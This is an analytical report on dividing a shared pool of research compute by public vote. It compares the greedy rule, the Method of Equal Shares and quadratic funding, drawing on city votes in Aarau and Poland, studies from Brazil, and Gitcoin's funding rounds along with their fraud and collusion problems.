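The Swiss city of Aarau is a well-documented case of a public vote on local projects. According to *Stadtidee*, the city's own final report (Odermatt, Good and Najdl, 2025), the city planned for about a year before inviting ideas in February 2023. People sent in 161 over five weeks. City staff checked whether each was feasible, and the proposers met at an "ideas exchange" to improve or merge their plans. The remaining 33 went to a two-week online vote in June. The city mailed flyers about the vote to every household and checked voters' social security numbers. The 17 winners had until the end of 2024 to carry out their projects.

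### The usual count

Most cities use what researchers call the greedy rule. Officials go through the projects from most votes to fewest and fund each one that the remaining budget can cover. In the example pool, this funds the three medical projects that 60 people approved and leaves the other 40 people with nothing.

Those 60 people are at least a majority. Suppose only 30 favour medicine and the other 70 split evenly between seven other goals. The medical projects still come top, with 30 approvals each against 10 for each of the others, so 30% of the voters direct all of the compute. Pierczyński and Skowron (2022) call this the tyranny of the largest minority. They found a similar problem in Warsaw, where cycling projects crowded out many others. If the city had dropped half of the cycling projects, which had 32,000 votes in total, it could have paid for other projects with more than 200,000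 votes.

The greedy rule doesn't always exclude so many people. Pabulib, an archive of participatory budgeting data, has a Polish vote with 78,904 ballots in which 92% of voters got at least one project they had chosen. The ballot count matches Warsaw's in 2023. But a voter who can choose ten projects is quite likely to choose at least one winner, and more than half of all approvals in that vote went to projects that lost.

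### An equal share for every voter

The Method of Equal Shares tries to give each group of voters control over its part of the budget. According to *Resources*, a reading list on the method's website, Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron presented the version for participatory budgeting at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. It works as if voters clubbed together to buy projects:

1. Divide the budget equally among the voters. In the example pool each of the 100 people gets 10 GPU-years.
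2. For each project, find the smallest payment, p, at which its supporters can cover the cost. Everyone who approved the project pays p, or whatever they have left if that is less.
3. Fund the project with the lowest p and deduct the payments.
4. Repeat until no project's supporters can afford it.

In symbols, if supporter i has b(i) left, then p is the smallest number for which

Σ min(b(i), p) = cost of the project

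where the sum runs over the project's supporters. This version counts a voter's benefit as the number of approved projects that get funded. Each project is worth one unit to everyone who approved it, so the rule always buys the cheapest available unit of benefit.

At the start, cancer would take 400/60, or 6.67, GPU-years from each supporter. Dementia and antibiotics would each take 5 per supporter, and safety testing and crop disease would each take 10.

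| Round | Project funded | Each supporter pays | Each supporter has left | Pool used so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dementia | 300/60 = 5 | 5 | 300 |
| 2 | Antibiotics | 300/60 = 5 | 0 | 600 |
| 3 | Safety testing | 250/25 = 10 | 0 | 850 |
| 4 | Crop disease | 150/15 = 10 | 0 | 1,000 |

Dementia and antibiotics tie in the first round, but their order doesn't affect the result. Cancer drops out after round 1 because its 60 supporters have only 300 GPU-years left between them. The four winners use exactly 1,000 GPU-years, and every voter supported at least one of them.

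The outcome can depend on how the rule measures benefit. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) notes that the method works with any measure, and uses one in which a project that costs twice as much is worth twice as much to its supporters. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* describes an equivalent procedure, which funds the project with the most votes among people who can still pay. Under this procedure, the three medical projects tie. A random tie-break would pick cancer a third of the time, leaving its supporters with only 200 GPU-years, too little for dementia or antibiotics.

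Measuring benefit by the number of projects funded favours small projects, and proposers could exploit this. If the cancer team split its work into four stages of 100 GPU-years, each stage would use only 1.67 GPU-years of each supporter's share. The rule would fund all four first, and dementia and antibiotics would both lose, although the research had not changed. Measuring benefit by compute instead mostly removes the incentive to split projects, but it also gives up the preference for small projects that lets the same compute satisfy more people. Organisers who keep the simple count would have to forbid proposers from splitting projects that only make sense as a whole.

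### Wieliczka, Aarau and Świecie

*Election Results*, on the Equal Shares website, lists three public votes that used the method, all in 2023. For two of them, it also gives the number of projects the greedy rule would have funded from the same ballots.

| Place | Budget | Voters | Projects on the ballot | Funded | Funded under the greedy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wieliczka, Poland | 1,000,000 złoty | 6,586 | 64 | 30 | 23 |
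| Aarau, Switzerland | 50,000 francs | about 1,700 | 33 | 17 | 7 |
| Świecie, Poland | 1,070,000 złoty | 2,553 | 22 | 17 | no figure |

Wieliczka was the first to use Equal Shares, in a vote on environmental projects. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023) reports that 18% of voters got none of the projects they had voted for, compared with 28% under the greedy rule. Equal Shares left out four expensive projects with 1,453 votes in total and funded eleven others with 2,414. The greedy rule would have funded nothing in the southern part of the municipality, and some residents would have lived 6.1 km from the nearest project instead of at most 3.4 km.

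In Aarau too, every district got part of the money, whereas at least one would have got nothing under the greedy rule, according to *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023). Voters there had ten points to spread over at least three projects.

These are real improvements in how widely a budget reaches, but the comparisons have limits. They rely on recounting ballots cast under Equal Shares, and people might vote differently under another rule. The method's three inventors were also on the team that analysed Wieliczka's result. And a count of satisfied voters can't show whether eleven small projects did more good than four large ones. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024) raises this concern, using many past votes to show that Equal Shares tends to fund more projects that are each less popular, and often drops one of the four most popular. In the example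 pool, Equal Shares drops cancer, which tied for first place.

Equal Shares also tends to leave money unspent, because some voters' shares are too small to buy anything they want. *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting* (2023) describes how Wieliczka dealt with this. A computer repeatedly raised everyone's imaginary share by one złoty and reran the count, stopping when no other project would fit in the real budget or just before the winners' total cost exceeded it. Each voter's share rose from about 151 złoty to 313. One 50,000-złoty project lost because its supporters had only 49,998 złoty left.

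Half of Wieliczka's voters had chosen only one project, perhaps because a friend or a local school had asked them to support it. If that project lost, their share of the budget funded nothing. Świecie responded by requiring voters to choose at least three projects, according to *Świecie 2023*. It also required the percentage of voters supporting a project to be at least a third of the percentage of the budget it would use. This rule excluded a proposal that would have taken 48% of the money with the support of 15% of the voters.

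### Did the vote improve lives in Brazil?

Voter satisfaction doesn't show that participatory budgeting improves results. The best evidence on results comes from Brazil, because so many of its cities adopted participatory budgeting at different times. One Project claims that it cut infant mortality there by 20%, but the original studies support a smaller effect.

Gonçalves compared 3,650 areas from 1990 to 2004, of which 228 used participatory budgeting at some point. The analysis controlled for fixed differences between areas, nationwide changes from year to year, the mayor's party, the size of the budget and trends within each state. Areas that adopted the method spent about 3 percentage points more of their budgets on health and sanitation, which had taken about 11% in 1990. Total spending per person did not change, so the money came mainly from housing, education and administration. Infant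 deaths fell by about 2 for every 1,000 infants, or 9%.

The adopters were richer and more urban than other areas, so Gonçalves ran stricter tests. One matched each adopter to an area with similar income or schooling, and another used only adopters and the timing of adoption. In both, the estimated effect on deaths fell by roughly half, to about 1 in 1,000 infants, and was only marginally significant. The estimated rise in health and sanitation spending also shrank, to between 1 and 2 percentage points. None of these tests can fully separate the effect of the method from that of the kind of mayor who chooses it, because a mayor of any party who cared about poor districts might have built more sewers anyway.

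Touchton and Wampler (2014), in *Improving Social Well-Being Through New Democratic Institutions*, studied the 253 Brazilian cities with at least 100,000 people from 1989 to 2008, and matched cities that used participatory budgeting with similar ones that did not. They calculated that infant mortality was 11% lower with participatory budgeting. It was 19% lower in cities that had used it for at least eight years than in cities that had used it for less than four. One Project presumably has this sort of figure in mind.

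These percentages look too high. The regression behind the 11% shows about 0.9 fewer deaths, apparently per 1,000 births. That would be an 11% drop only if the usual rate were about 8, but Brazil's average was 33 in 2000, and large cities are unlikely to have had rates that low. Gonçalves also found one fewer death per 1,000 in the stricter tests, so that seems the safest estimate. An earlier study by Boulding and Wampler, which covered only 1991 to 2000, found no dramatic improvement in well-being.

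Preventing even one death in 1,000 is a large effect for a change in how a city makes its budget. It suggests that voters can move money towards something valuable when they can see what they lack. People know when they don't have a sewer, but very few know which disease researchers could make the most progress on with another 300 GPU-years.

### Who votes, and who organises

Even at its height, Porto Alegre's process drew fewer than 2% of residents in a year, although Gonçalves notes that smaller places often reached 20%. Aarau has some 22,000 residents, and about 1,330 of them voted. The city had hoped for 5,000 voters in total, but only about a third of that number took part after about four months of publicity. The number of voters can also fall as the novelty wears off. Zambrano and colleagues list 95,899 voters in Warsaw in 2021 and 75,255 in 2024, though Toulouse's total rose from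 4,532 to 7,260 between 2022 and 2024.

Low turnout matters less if the voters resemble everyone else, but in Porto Alegre they did not. A 2002 survey found that participants were, unusually, poorer and less skilled than the average resident, and more often women, retired people and supporters of the Workers' Party. Poor residents had the most to gain from drains and paving, and the rules favoured their districts. The councillors elected by the participants, however, were richer and better educated than average.

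A compute pool offers nothing as tangible as new drains to draw people to vote, so the most likely voters are those who already know what a GPU-year is or who work in a field that wants some. Suppose 25 of 100 people favour AI safety, and 80% of them vote, but only 20% of the other 75 do. Safety supporters then cast 20 of the 35 votes, and Equal Shares lets them direct 57% of the pool. The method divides the pool in proportion to the views of voters rather than the whole public, and no counting rule can correct for people who don't vote.

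Organised groups have long done well in these contests. In Brazil, neighbourhoods usually got delegates in proportion to attendance, so a residents' association could gain influence by bringing more people. A medical charity with a large mailing list could do the same online, even without paid campaigning. Under the greedy rule, a bloc that outnumbers every other bloc can take the whole budget. Equal Shares limits that bloc to a part of the budget proportional to its share of the voters, which is a strong argument for using Equal Shares when the stakes are high.

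Equal Shares creates a new temptation to free-ride. A voter who is confident that the dementia project will win can leave it off their ballot and save their 5 GPU-years for a less certain project. The other supporters each contribute slightly more and may never notice. If too many voters try this, the project fails even though they all want it. Voters need good information about how others will vote to do this safely, which is hard to get in a one-off vote but easier when the same groups compete every year.

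### The choices officials make before the vote

Zambrano and colleagues report that Cambridge, Massachusetts, received more than 1,300 proposals in one cycle and put 20 on the ballot. The people who screened the proposals eliminated far more of them than the residents' vote did. Zambrano and colleagues describe this stage as obscure and poorly documented in most cities, with committees that lack clear objectives, and they propose software to help with it. Some screening is unavoidable, because nobody can compare 1,300 projects, and Aarau's staff found that vague proposals took a lot of work to check.

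Estimates of how much compute each project needs are as important as the shortlist. If a technical reviewer decides that the safety project needs 280 GPU-years instead of 250, its 25 supporters' shares no longer cover it. Dementia, antibiotics and crop disease still win and use 750. Wieliczka's remedy does not help, because by the time the shares are large enough to cover the safety project, the four winners would need 1,030, more than the whole pool. A 12% increase in one estimate therefore leaves the safety group without its only project and a quarter of the pool unassigned. The 25 supporters would have reason to ask who made the estimate, even if other researchers could run small jobs on the spare chips, as they do in Canada.

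A pool's organisers could reduce this power by publishing every rejection with a reason and letting proposers appeal or shrink their request. They could also have scientific reviewers remove weak proposals, which is the task reviewers do best, and let voters rank the rest.

### Small budgets and broken promises

The budgets that residents divide are often tiny. Warsaw's 2024 vote covered about €7.1 million, or €94 per voter, and Aarau's covered little more than 2 francs per resident. Budgets in Brazil were larger. Touchton and Wampler report that the process covered between 10% and 100% of a city's new capital spending, and One Project says that Porto Alegre's reached $160 million in one year. The example pool, worth about $26 million, would be large by European standards.

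Small budgets also make the process look expensive. By January 2025, Aarau had spent about 59,000 francs on outside help, publicity and events, not counting its own staff, while the projects themselves had cost 29,000. Odermatt and colleagues point out that this was a first attempt and that an accompanying research project added work. Publicity and software cost much the same whether voters divide 50,000 francs or 50 million, so cost is much less of an objection for a large pool.

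Some projects that win a public vote are never completed. By the end of 2024, nine of Aarau's 17 winning projects had finished, five had extensions and three had failed. One of the three, a community field, failed because no suitable land could be found. Voters had approved ideas that looked feasible on paper. A research project can fail in the same way if the data it needs turn out to be unavailable.

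Undelivered projects may have done lasting damage to participatory budgeting in Brazil. The number of cities using it peaked at 137 in 2004 and then fell steadily, according to *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?*, which attributes the decline mainly to a shortage of money. New fiscal laws limited what municipalities could spend, other rules reserved more of their revenue for health and education, and investment fell by about a fifth between 1998 and 2004. Residents kept choosing projects that cities could no longer build, and mayors lost interest in a process that disappointed people. Between 1996 and 2016, cities with larger budgets per person and more investment were more likely to keep participatory budgeting.

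Other researchers think the Workers' Party stopped needing its showcase after it won the presidency in 2002. Both explanations can be partly true, but cities run by other parties also abandoned the method, which the shortage of money explains better. In Porto Alegre, the Workers' Party lost the 2004 city election, later mayors gave the process less weight, and the city suspended it in 2017.

A compute pool could avoid some of this trouble if the organisers contracted for the chips before the vote. A pool that depends on a company's continuing donations would be in the same position as a Brazilian city in 2005, because the donor could pause its contribution after people had voted.

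### Playgrounds and protein folding

Most residents can judge a proposed playground because they know the street and whether their children have anywhere to play, and a year later they can see whether the swings work. They have no similar way to judge a computing run that predicts how proteins fold. They would have to rely on the title, the summary and perhaps the team's reputation, and might never learn whether the work was any good. One Project itself recommends participatory budgeting for decisions "where affected communities can meaningfully assess priorities", and most individual research projects don't meet that condition. Voters could assess goals more easily, but their votes would have to be counted differently because they would be dividing the pool by percentages.

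Voters also seem to prefer things they can see. Martela (2020), in *Wpływ budżetu obywatelskiego na przestrzeń polskich miast*, found that the winning projects in Polish votes for 2017 were mostly recreation grounds, sports facilities and roads, with few cultural or educational projects. Gonçalves suspects that Brazilians may have favoured paving and drains partly because anyone could check whether the city had built them. With compute, the same preference would probably favour a named disease over a method for testing AI systems, because people can't see the accidents that testing prevents. Attendance in Porto Alegre rose sharply after residents saw the first works, but votes on compute would give weaker feedback, since a drug candidate may take ten years to reach a patient.

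The larger difference is that most of the people who benefit from research will have no vote, because the benefits spread across borders and generations. The people who vote on a neighbourhood park, by contrast, are roughly the people who will use it. In the example pool, crop research gets 150 GPU-years because 15 of the 100 voters favour it. With the same votes, it would get the same amount whether the disease threatened ten farms or ten million. Voters can think of others, as the Austrian council did when it funded homeless shelters, but neither counting rule requires them to.

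A compute pool could adapt Porto Alegre's weights for poverty and need. It could publish an estimate of how many people outside the electorate each project might help, and give projects with high estimates an advantage in the count. But someone would have to make those estimates for research that has not happened yet, and every applicant would have a reason to inflate them.

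## Can small donations steer a matching fund?

On most participatory budgeting ballots, voters can show which projects they approve of but not how much they care about them. In quadratic funding, people donate their own money to projects, and a shared matching fund adds to their donations.

Simpler matching schemes are common. New York City, for example, has added $6 for every $1 of small donations to candidates for local office. In *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) objected that organisers choose such ratios more or less arbitrarily, and derived a rule from economic theory instead.

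### The rule

Under quadratic funding, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ is the first donor's gift, c₂ the second's, and so on. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100 and the project receives $10,000. The donors supply $100 of this and the matching fund supplies the other $9,900. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10 and the project receives $100, with no top-up at all.

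Multiplying out the square shows that every pair of donors adds twice the square root of the product of their gifts to the top-up, or $2 if both gave $1. A hundred donors giving $1 each form 4,950 pairs, which produce the $9,900 top-up. A single donor forms no pairs and so gets no top-up. The rule favours large groups so heavily because doubling the number of donors roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

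### Why it should produce the right amount

Suppose a research programme with F dollars of funding is worth 2√F dollars to each of 100 people. With $100 it is worth $20 to each person, and with $10,000 it is worth $200. An extra dollar is worth 1/√F dollars to each person and 100/√F dollars to all 100 together. More funding is worthwhile as long as that total exceeds $1, so the efficient amount is $10,000.

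Without a match, a person gives another dollar only if they personally get at least a dollar of benefit from it. Donations therefore stop when the programme has $1 in total.

Under quadratic funding, once 100 people have given $1 each, another cent from any of them raises the programme's funding by about a dollar, because it also increases the match on everyone else's gifts. The programme's total funding is then $10,000, and at that level each donor values another dollar of funding at one cent. No donor has a reason to give more or less than $1, so the programme receives the efficient amount.

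The general proof takes only one more step. Each donor keeps giving until

Vᵢ′(F) = √cᵢ / (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)

where Vᵢ′(F) is the value of another dollar of funding to donor i. The right-hand side is that donor's share of the sum of square roots. These shares add up to 1, so the values on the left must do so too. The last dollar the project receives is therefore worth exactly $1 to all the donors together.

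### What the proof assumes

The result depends on assumptions that few real pools would satisfy. Each donor must act alone, consider only their own benefit, and know what a project is worth to them, which is hard when choosing between two protein-folding proposals. A dollar must also be worth the same to everyone, so Buterin and colleagues assume that society has dealt with unfair differences in wealth in some other way. Each extra dollar given to a project must add less value than the one before, and the fund must pay whatever top-ups the formula produces.

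Because no fund is unlimited, Buterin and colleagues offer a version that pays only a fraction, α, of each top-up. If α is 0.1, the research programme above receives about $119, with each person giving about 11 cents. This is much more than $1 but far less than $10,000. They argue that the shortage affects all widely supported projects equally. Each stops growing when another dollar would be worth about $10 to its donors, so moving money from one to another would not help.

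### The example pool as a matching fund

Suppose each of the 100 people in the example pool gives $1 to their preferred goal, and the organisers use the top-ups to divide the 1,000 GPU-years.

| Goal | Donors | Unscaled total | Top-up | Share of the pool in GPU-years | GPU-years per donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research | 60 | 3,600 | 3,540 | 814 | 13.6 |
| AI safety testing | 25 | 625 | 600 | 138 | 5.5 |
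| Crop disease | 15 | 225 | 210 | 48 | 3.2 |

The 60% who favour medicine direct 81% of the pool, and each has about four times as much influence as a crop supporter. Quadratic funding fails the proportionality test here.

Whether the 814 is also inefficient depends on how quickly the returns to compute diminish. If quadrupling a goal's compute doubles its value to each supporter, the table shows almost exactly the division that creates the most value. If every doubling of compute adds the same amount of value, the best division is 600, 250 and 150. The rule would produce roughly that division only if each medical donor gave a quarter as much as each crop donor, because a larger group's gifts attract a larger match. Real donors are more likely to give a round number of dollars than to calculate this, so the rule can give large groups more compute than the most valuable division would.

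The division also works badly for projects that need a fixed amount of compute. The safety project needs 250 GPU-years and gets 138, and the crop project needs 150 and gets 48, so neither can run. Medicine's share can run the cancer project and one of the other two medical projects, which together use 700 GPU-years and leave 300 of the pool's 1,000 unused.

Buterin and colleagues suggest letting people see the running totals and withdraw their donations until a project reaches the amount it needs, which would help the smaller groups pool their donations. If the 15 crop supporters moved their donations to AI safety, its 40 donors would attract 306 GPU-years, enough to run the safety project, but the crop supporters would have to give up on their own project.

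Under Equal Shares, a cancer team could gain an advantage by splitting its work into four small projects. Quadratic funding avoids this weakness because the total funding stays the same if the same donors spread the same money across the four projects.

### One donor with sixteen accounts

In a Sybil attack, one person gains influence by posing as many people. Suppose one of the 15 crop supporters gives $16 and the other 14 give $1 each. The square root of 16 is 4, so the unscaled total for crops is (14 + 4)², or 324. If the same donor opens 16 accounts and gives $1 from each, the total is (14 + 16)², or 900.

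After scaling, crop research gets 174 GPU-years instead of 66, enough for its project to run. The donor has spent the same $16 but gained another 107 GPU-years, worth about $2.8 million at the rent assumed earlier. The gain is large because only about $100 of donations determines how a $26 million pool is divided. Asking for larger donations would make the attack more expensive but also exclude people who cannot afford them.

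A fraudster can also steal from the fund. Buterin and colleagues describe someone who poses as 20 people when α is 0.1, and gives x dollars from each account to a project they secretly own. They pay 20x and the project receives about 40x. Buterin and colleagues conclude that without effective identity checks, quadratic funding "simply cannot get off the ground". If the fund gave out GPU-years instead of money, a thief could still profit by using the chips for commercial work or renting them out.

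The attack works on any rule that counts the square root of a person's stake. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) replayed votes at several crypto organisations, where members' votes normally depend on how many digital tokens they hold. At one of them, Uniswap, counting square roots instead would let an attacker with many accounts match the honest voters for an average of $74,900, about 4,000 times less than under ordinary token voting. The square-root rule is meant to weaken rich participants, but it helps them if they can buy identities cheaply. More honest voters might turn out to resist a visible attack, but they would have to raise its cost a great deal to make up the difference.

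### Friends, rings and popular causes

The crop donor could get the same result without fake accounts by keeping $1 and handing $1 each to 15 friends, who then donate it to crops. The total is again 900, but every donor is a real person, so an identity check finds nothing wrong.

Donors can also trade support without lying about who they are. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) calculates the gain for two voters who each care about a different project. If each gives half of their tokens to the other's project, both increase their voting power by a factor of √2, or about 41%.

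Buterin and colleagues point out that such rings are unstable. Suppose 100 people each put $1,000 into a sham project, α is 0.1, and they share the resulting $1 million equally. Each receives $10,000, a profit of $9,000. A member who secretly gives nothing would still receive $9,801, making $801 more than by contributing. If enough members reason this way, the ring collapses. But a ringleader who can see the donations can refuse to pay anyone who cheats.

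Donors can distort the result without conspiring if they care about one another. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) prove in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that quadratic funding then spends too much on some projects. The rule already makes each donor act as if the whole group's benefit mattered, so a donor who also gives for a friend's sake counts the friend's benefit twice.

Suppose one treatment would help two patients and another would help only one, but that one patient has nine relatives who also donate. If everyone gives $1, the first treatment's unscaled total is 4 and the second's is 100. The relatives are doing nothing wrong, and many people would admire them, but the treatment that helps fewer patients gets nearly all the compute.

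### What happened at Gitcoin

The longest record of quadratic funding comes from Gitcoin, a platform that raises money for open-source software and other public goods, mostly connected with the Ethereum blockchain. Companies and foundations supply the matching fund, staff and volunteers vet the projects, and anyone can donate during a fixed period. Gitcoin distributed $38,000 in its first round in 2019 and $4.4 million in its fifteenth, according to *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*. *Some thoughts on quadratic funding* puts its total quadratic funding at more than $50 million.

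Fraud grew along with the money. Gitcoin's *GR15 Fraud Report* compares five rounds:

| Round | Donors | Donors flagged as fake | Value of donations | Share of value from flagged donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 16,597 | 5% | $1.62 million | no figure |
| 12 | 27,260 | 30% | $3.21 million | 22% |
| 13 | 16,651 | 12% | $1.46 million | 5% |
| 14 | 44,736 | 36% | $1.74 million | 19% |
| 15 | 39,758 | 23% | $1.31 million | 17% |

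Gitcoin stopped flagged accounts from affecting the match. In round 15 this cost 26 projects more than $1,000 each, while 68 others each gained more than $1,000, which fits Gitcoin's view that a few bad actors were diverting money from many projects. Investigators also found a ring of 33 projects that stood to receive $250,000 in matching funds.

Many of the fake donors in round 14 distorted the match without trying to steal from the matching fund. Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* explains that they opened extra accounts to collect more of the free tokens they hoped projects would later give to early supporters.

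The detection system also made serious mistakes. Gitcoin estimated from human reviews that about 9,900 of the donors in round 14 were fake, but the system flagged 16,073. Even if it caught every fake account, it must have stripped about 6,000 real people of their influence. One cause was that Gitcoin cut human reviews from 12,000 in the previous round to 3,000, which saved an estimated $10,000 to $15,000 when about $879,000 of matching money was at stake.

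The rounds also had a problem that fraud detection could not solve. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight people from outside the company who managed Gitcoin rounds, and six complained that quadratic funding gave too much to the most popular projects. One said donors lacked time to read every description, so a project's success depended on how many people could remember its name. Another said projects with many friends in the industry could "slightly farm the mechanism". Eight interviews are not many, but the complaint matches the theory and contradicts the assumption that donors are well informed. In a compute pool, a famous cancer institute would have the same advantage over an obscure group that tests AI systems.

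### Repairs and what they cost

Gitcoin's first line of defence was Passport, a digital identity for which users collected "stamps" by linking accounts with services such as Google and GitHub. In round 14, these and similar checks could raise the weight of a user's donations in the match from 50% to as much as 150%. The stamps were only a partial defence. Gitcoin's *Insights from GR15 Identity analysis* found that 58% of the accounts it removed in round 15 had Passports.

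Stricter checks also keep out honest people. Gitcoin gives the example of 100 would-be donors, 20 of them fake. If it demands many proofs of identity, perhaps 20 people complete them all, another 20 complete some, and the rest cannot take part. If it admits everyone and looks for fakes afterwards, it might remove 15 accounts, including two honest ones, and miss seven fakes. The second approach gives many more people a say but lets some fraud through.

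A national compute pool could avoid much of this trouble by checking donors against official records, as Aarau did with its voters. A worldwide pool has no such records, and AI may make convincing fake donors cheaper to create.

Identity checks can't stop real people from colluding, so another repair caps the combined top-up that any pair of donors can attract across all projects. This weakens a ring whose members all donate to the same ten projects. Gitcoin's *How to Attack and Defend Quadratic Funding* (2022) explored ways to collude under both this pairwise version and the original. The cap also penalises two cancer researchers who honestly agree about ten projects. It would not change the division of the example pool, since each person there supports only one goal and every pair attracts the same $2. It also wouldn't stop the donor with 16 accounts, because each pair of accounts attracts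 so little.

Miller and colleagues, including Weyl, one of the inventors of quadratic funding, designed a replacement rule that gives less weight to support from people who are connected to one another. In an extreme version, the organiser treats the 16 crop accounts as a single donor and adds up their gifts before taking the square root. The total then falls from 900 back to 324, so the attack gains nothing, whether the accounts belong to one fraudster or to 16 close friends.

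Within about 18 months, organisers had used the new rule in 89% of Gitcoin's rounds and distributed just over $4 million with it. The managers Miller and colleagues interviewed strongly preferred it for distributing money. It also did better than the original rule in simulations where donors cared about one another. These results are good evidence that organisers found the rule fairer, but they cannot show that the money went to better projects.

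Discounting connected donors also has drawbacks. If all 15 crop supporters come from the same farming district, the rule might count them as barely more than one person, even though they share a real need. At the extreme, treating each goal's supporters as one donor removes every top-up. Somebody has to decide which connections matter and how much, and it becomes harder for donors to work out what their gift will achieve. Some may also learn to hide their connections by giving small sums to unrelated projects.

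Buterin and colleagues also consider letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. If 30 people give $1 in favour of a project and 10 give $1 against it, the total is (30 − 10)², or 400, instead of 900. Opponents could use this against a fraud, or against AI research they consider dangerous, such as work on viruses. But an organised group could also use it to attack a project just because they dislike the people involved.

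### A repaired round, and a change of direction

In October 2025, the donation platform Giveth ran a round for Gitcoin that funded Ethereum developer tools and combined several of these defences. Donors had to reach a minimum Passport score, and only gifts of more than $1 counted towards the match, according to Giveth's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results*. Giveth also discounted connected donors, capped each project at 5% of the fund, and then looked for remaining fake donors by hand. It reported that removing them made no practical difference to the result, which suggests that the discount worked.

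The round was small, though. Gitcoin reports that 1,028 donors steered a matching fund of $200,000 by giving $29,739 to 55 projects. Ten projects reached the cap of $10,000 each, so the cap, not the formula, set the awards for half of the fund. Human Passport, the identity tool that donors used to qualify, had the most donors, at 604. It may have deserved their support, but it was also the one project that nearly all donors must have heard of.

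By then, Gitcoin was already cutting back. It had closed its grants software business in May 2025 because, as Gitcoin (2025) explained, costs had been exceeding revenue for some time. In *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative*, Mathilda DV.eth (2026) warned that carrying on as a general grants programme could mean "a drift toward irrelevance", and proposed replacing the large general rounds with smaller campaigns that had selected projects, explicit criteria and payments tied to milestones.

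By July, Gitcoin had a different plan, centred on an app for finding local businesses, events and volunteer work. It still had a $10.2 million matching fund, planned a funding round for October, and intended to offer quadratic funding to people outside the crypto industry (Gitcoin, 2026). Money and strategy explain much of its retreat from large rounds, so the retreat is weak evidence against the quadratic funding formula.

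Others still use the method in modified forms. Between April 23 and May 14, 2026, a round for Ethereum security distributed a matching fund of 637 ETH, Ethereum's currency, among 134 projects. EtherWorld's *Ethereum Security QF Round Closes With Record 637 ETH Matching Pool* (2026) describes the allocation as "expert-weighted". Expert weighting addresses donors' lack of knowledge but moves some of the power back to specialists. A compute pool that gave expert donors extra weight would have to decide who counts as an expert on medicine, AI safety and crops.

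Gitcoin's rounds were at least quick. People could donate for about two weeks, whereas an assembly or a participatory budget usually takes months. But *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* reports that these short campaigns tired out donors and projects. Staff also had to screen applications, about 1,150 of them in round 15. As in participatory budgeting, this screening determines what donors can choose from.

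### Paying for work after it succeeds

Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, runs Retroactive Public Goods Funding, which rewards work that has already benefited the network so that voters don't have to predict which projects will succeed. Selected voters, called badgeholders, decide how much each project deserves. They cannot split their votes among extra accounts, so Sybil attacks are much less of a concern, but they can still collude.

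*Opening the RetroPGF ballot box* counts 21,813 votes on 643 projects in the third round, cast by more than 100 voters, an average of up to about 200 each. At ten minutes per project, a voter with 200 votes to cast would need most of a working week to review them. Some voters probably got tired and relied on familiar names.

Optimism's *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* concluded that very large rounds "devolve into popularity contests". Everyone had voted on everything in 2023, but in 2024 Optimism tried smaller rounds on separate topics, expert voters, and votes based on measurements of each project's effects. Optimism also found that a yearly cycle gave feedback too slowly, and admitted that it had struggled to measure whether the programme worked.

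Optimism's experience suggests that the quadratic formula is not the only reason popular projects do so well. Its small group of selected voters, who judged finished work, also favored popular projects when the list was too long. Shorter lists would probably help a compute pool under any counting rule.

Rewarding teams afterwards is harder with compute than with money. A team needs compute before it can start, so the pool would have to offer a successful team chip time for its next project or pay back what it had spent on chips. Either way, teams that could afford the first project would have an advantage. Rewarding visible results would also put safety testing at a disadvantage, since nobody sees the accidents it prevents.

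### Crowdfunding for AI work

FablePool is a crowdfunding site where strangers jointly pay for AI work. Someone posts an instruction, other people contribute 25 cents or more, and an AI agent tries to carry out the task in stages while a public ledger records the spending. The site has no matching fund or quadratic rule. Its *Discover* page listed five projects, and the most successful had raised $5 towards an estimated cost of $152.

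A quadratic match would greatly increase such small sums. If 20 people gave 25 cents each, the project would receive $100 instead of $5. But someone would have to supply the other $95, and a site with so few donors would be easy to cheat, since one person with 20 accounts and $5 could claim the same $100.

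## How does wealth capture these decisions?

Opening 20 accounts is cheating, but all four methods also let people with money gain influence over a compute pool without breaking any rule.

### Sixteen dollars each

Suppose the 25 AI safety supporters in the example pool are well-paid engineers who give $16 each, while the other 75 people still give $1. The square root of 16 is 4, so safety's unscaled total is (25 × 4)², or $10,000. Subtracting the $400 that the engineers gave leaves a top-up of $9,600, against $3,540 for medicine and $210 for crops. When the organisers scale these top-ups to fit the pool, the engineers direct 719 GPU-years to safety, which is 72% of the compute, although they are only a quarter of the people. Medicine gets 265 GPU-years and crops get 16.

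The engineers spent $375 more than they would have at $1 each, and this moved 581 GPU-years, worth about $15 million at the rent assumed earlier.

The square root limits the influence of a rich person acting alone but does little to limit that of a rich group. If one engineer gave $376 and the other 24 gave $1 each, the group would spend the same $400 but get only 283 GPU-years. When every member gives 16 times as much, however, the group's top-up also grows 16-fold. Dividing the pool in proportion to donations would give safety 842 GPU-years, so the quadratic rule is only somewhat better.

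A $16 gift may reflect strong feeling or a high salary, and its size doesn't show which. The engineers may have given more because they care more, which is what the rule is meant to measure. But if a dollar matters a sixteenth as much to an engineer as to a crop supporter, the engineer's $16 and the crop supporter's $1 are equal sacrifices, yet the engineer directs about 29 GPU-years and the crop supporter about one.

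Organisers could cap gifts or give everyone an equal voucher that they can spend only on projects in the pool. The table assumes the engineers would still give $16 if the rules let them.

| Rule | Medicine | AI safety | Crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 265 | 719 | 16 |
| Gifts capped at $4 | 576 | 390 | 34 |
| Gifts capped at $1 | 814 | 138 | 48 |
| Equal vouchers with a quadratic match | 814 | 138 | 48 |
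| Equal vouchers worth 10 GPU-years each, no match | 600 | 250 | 150 |

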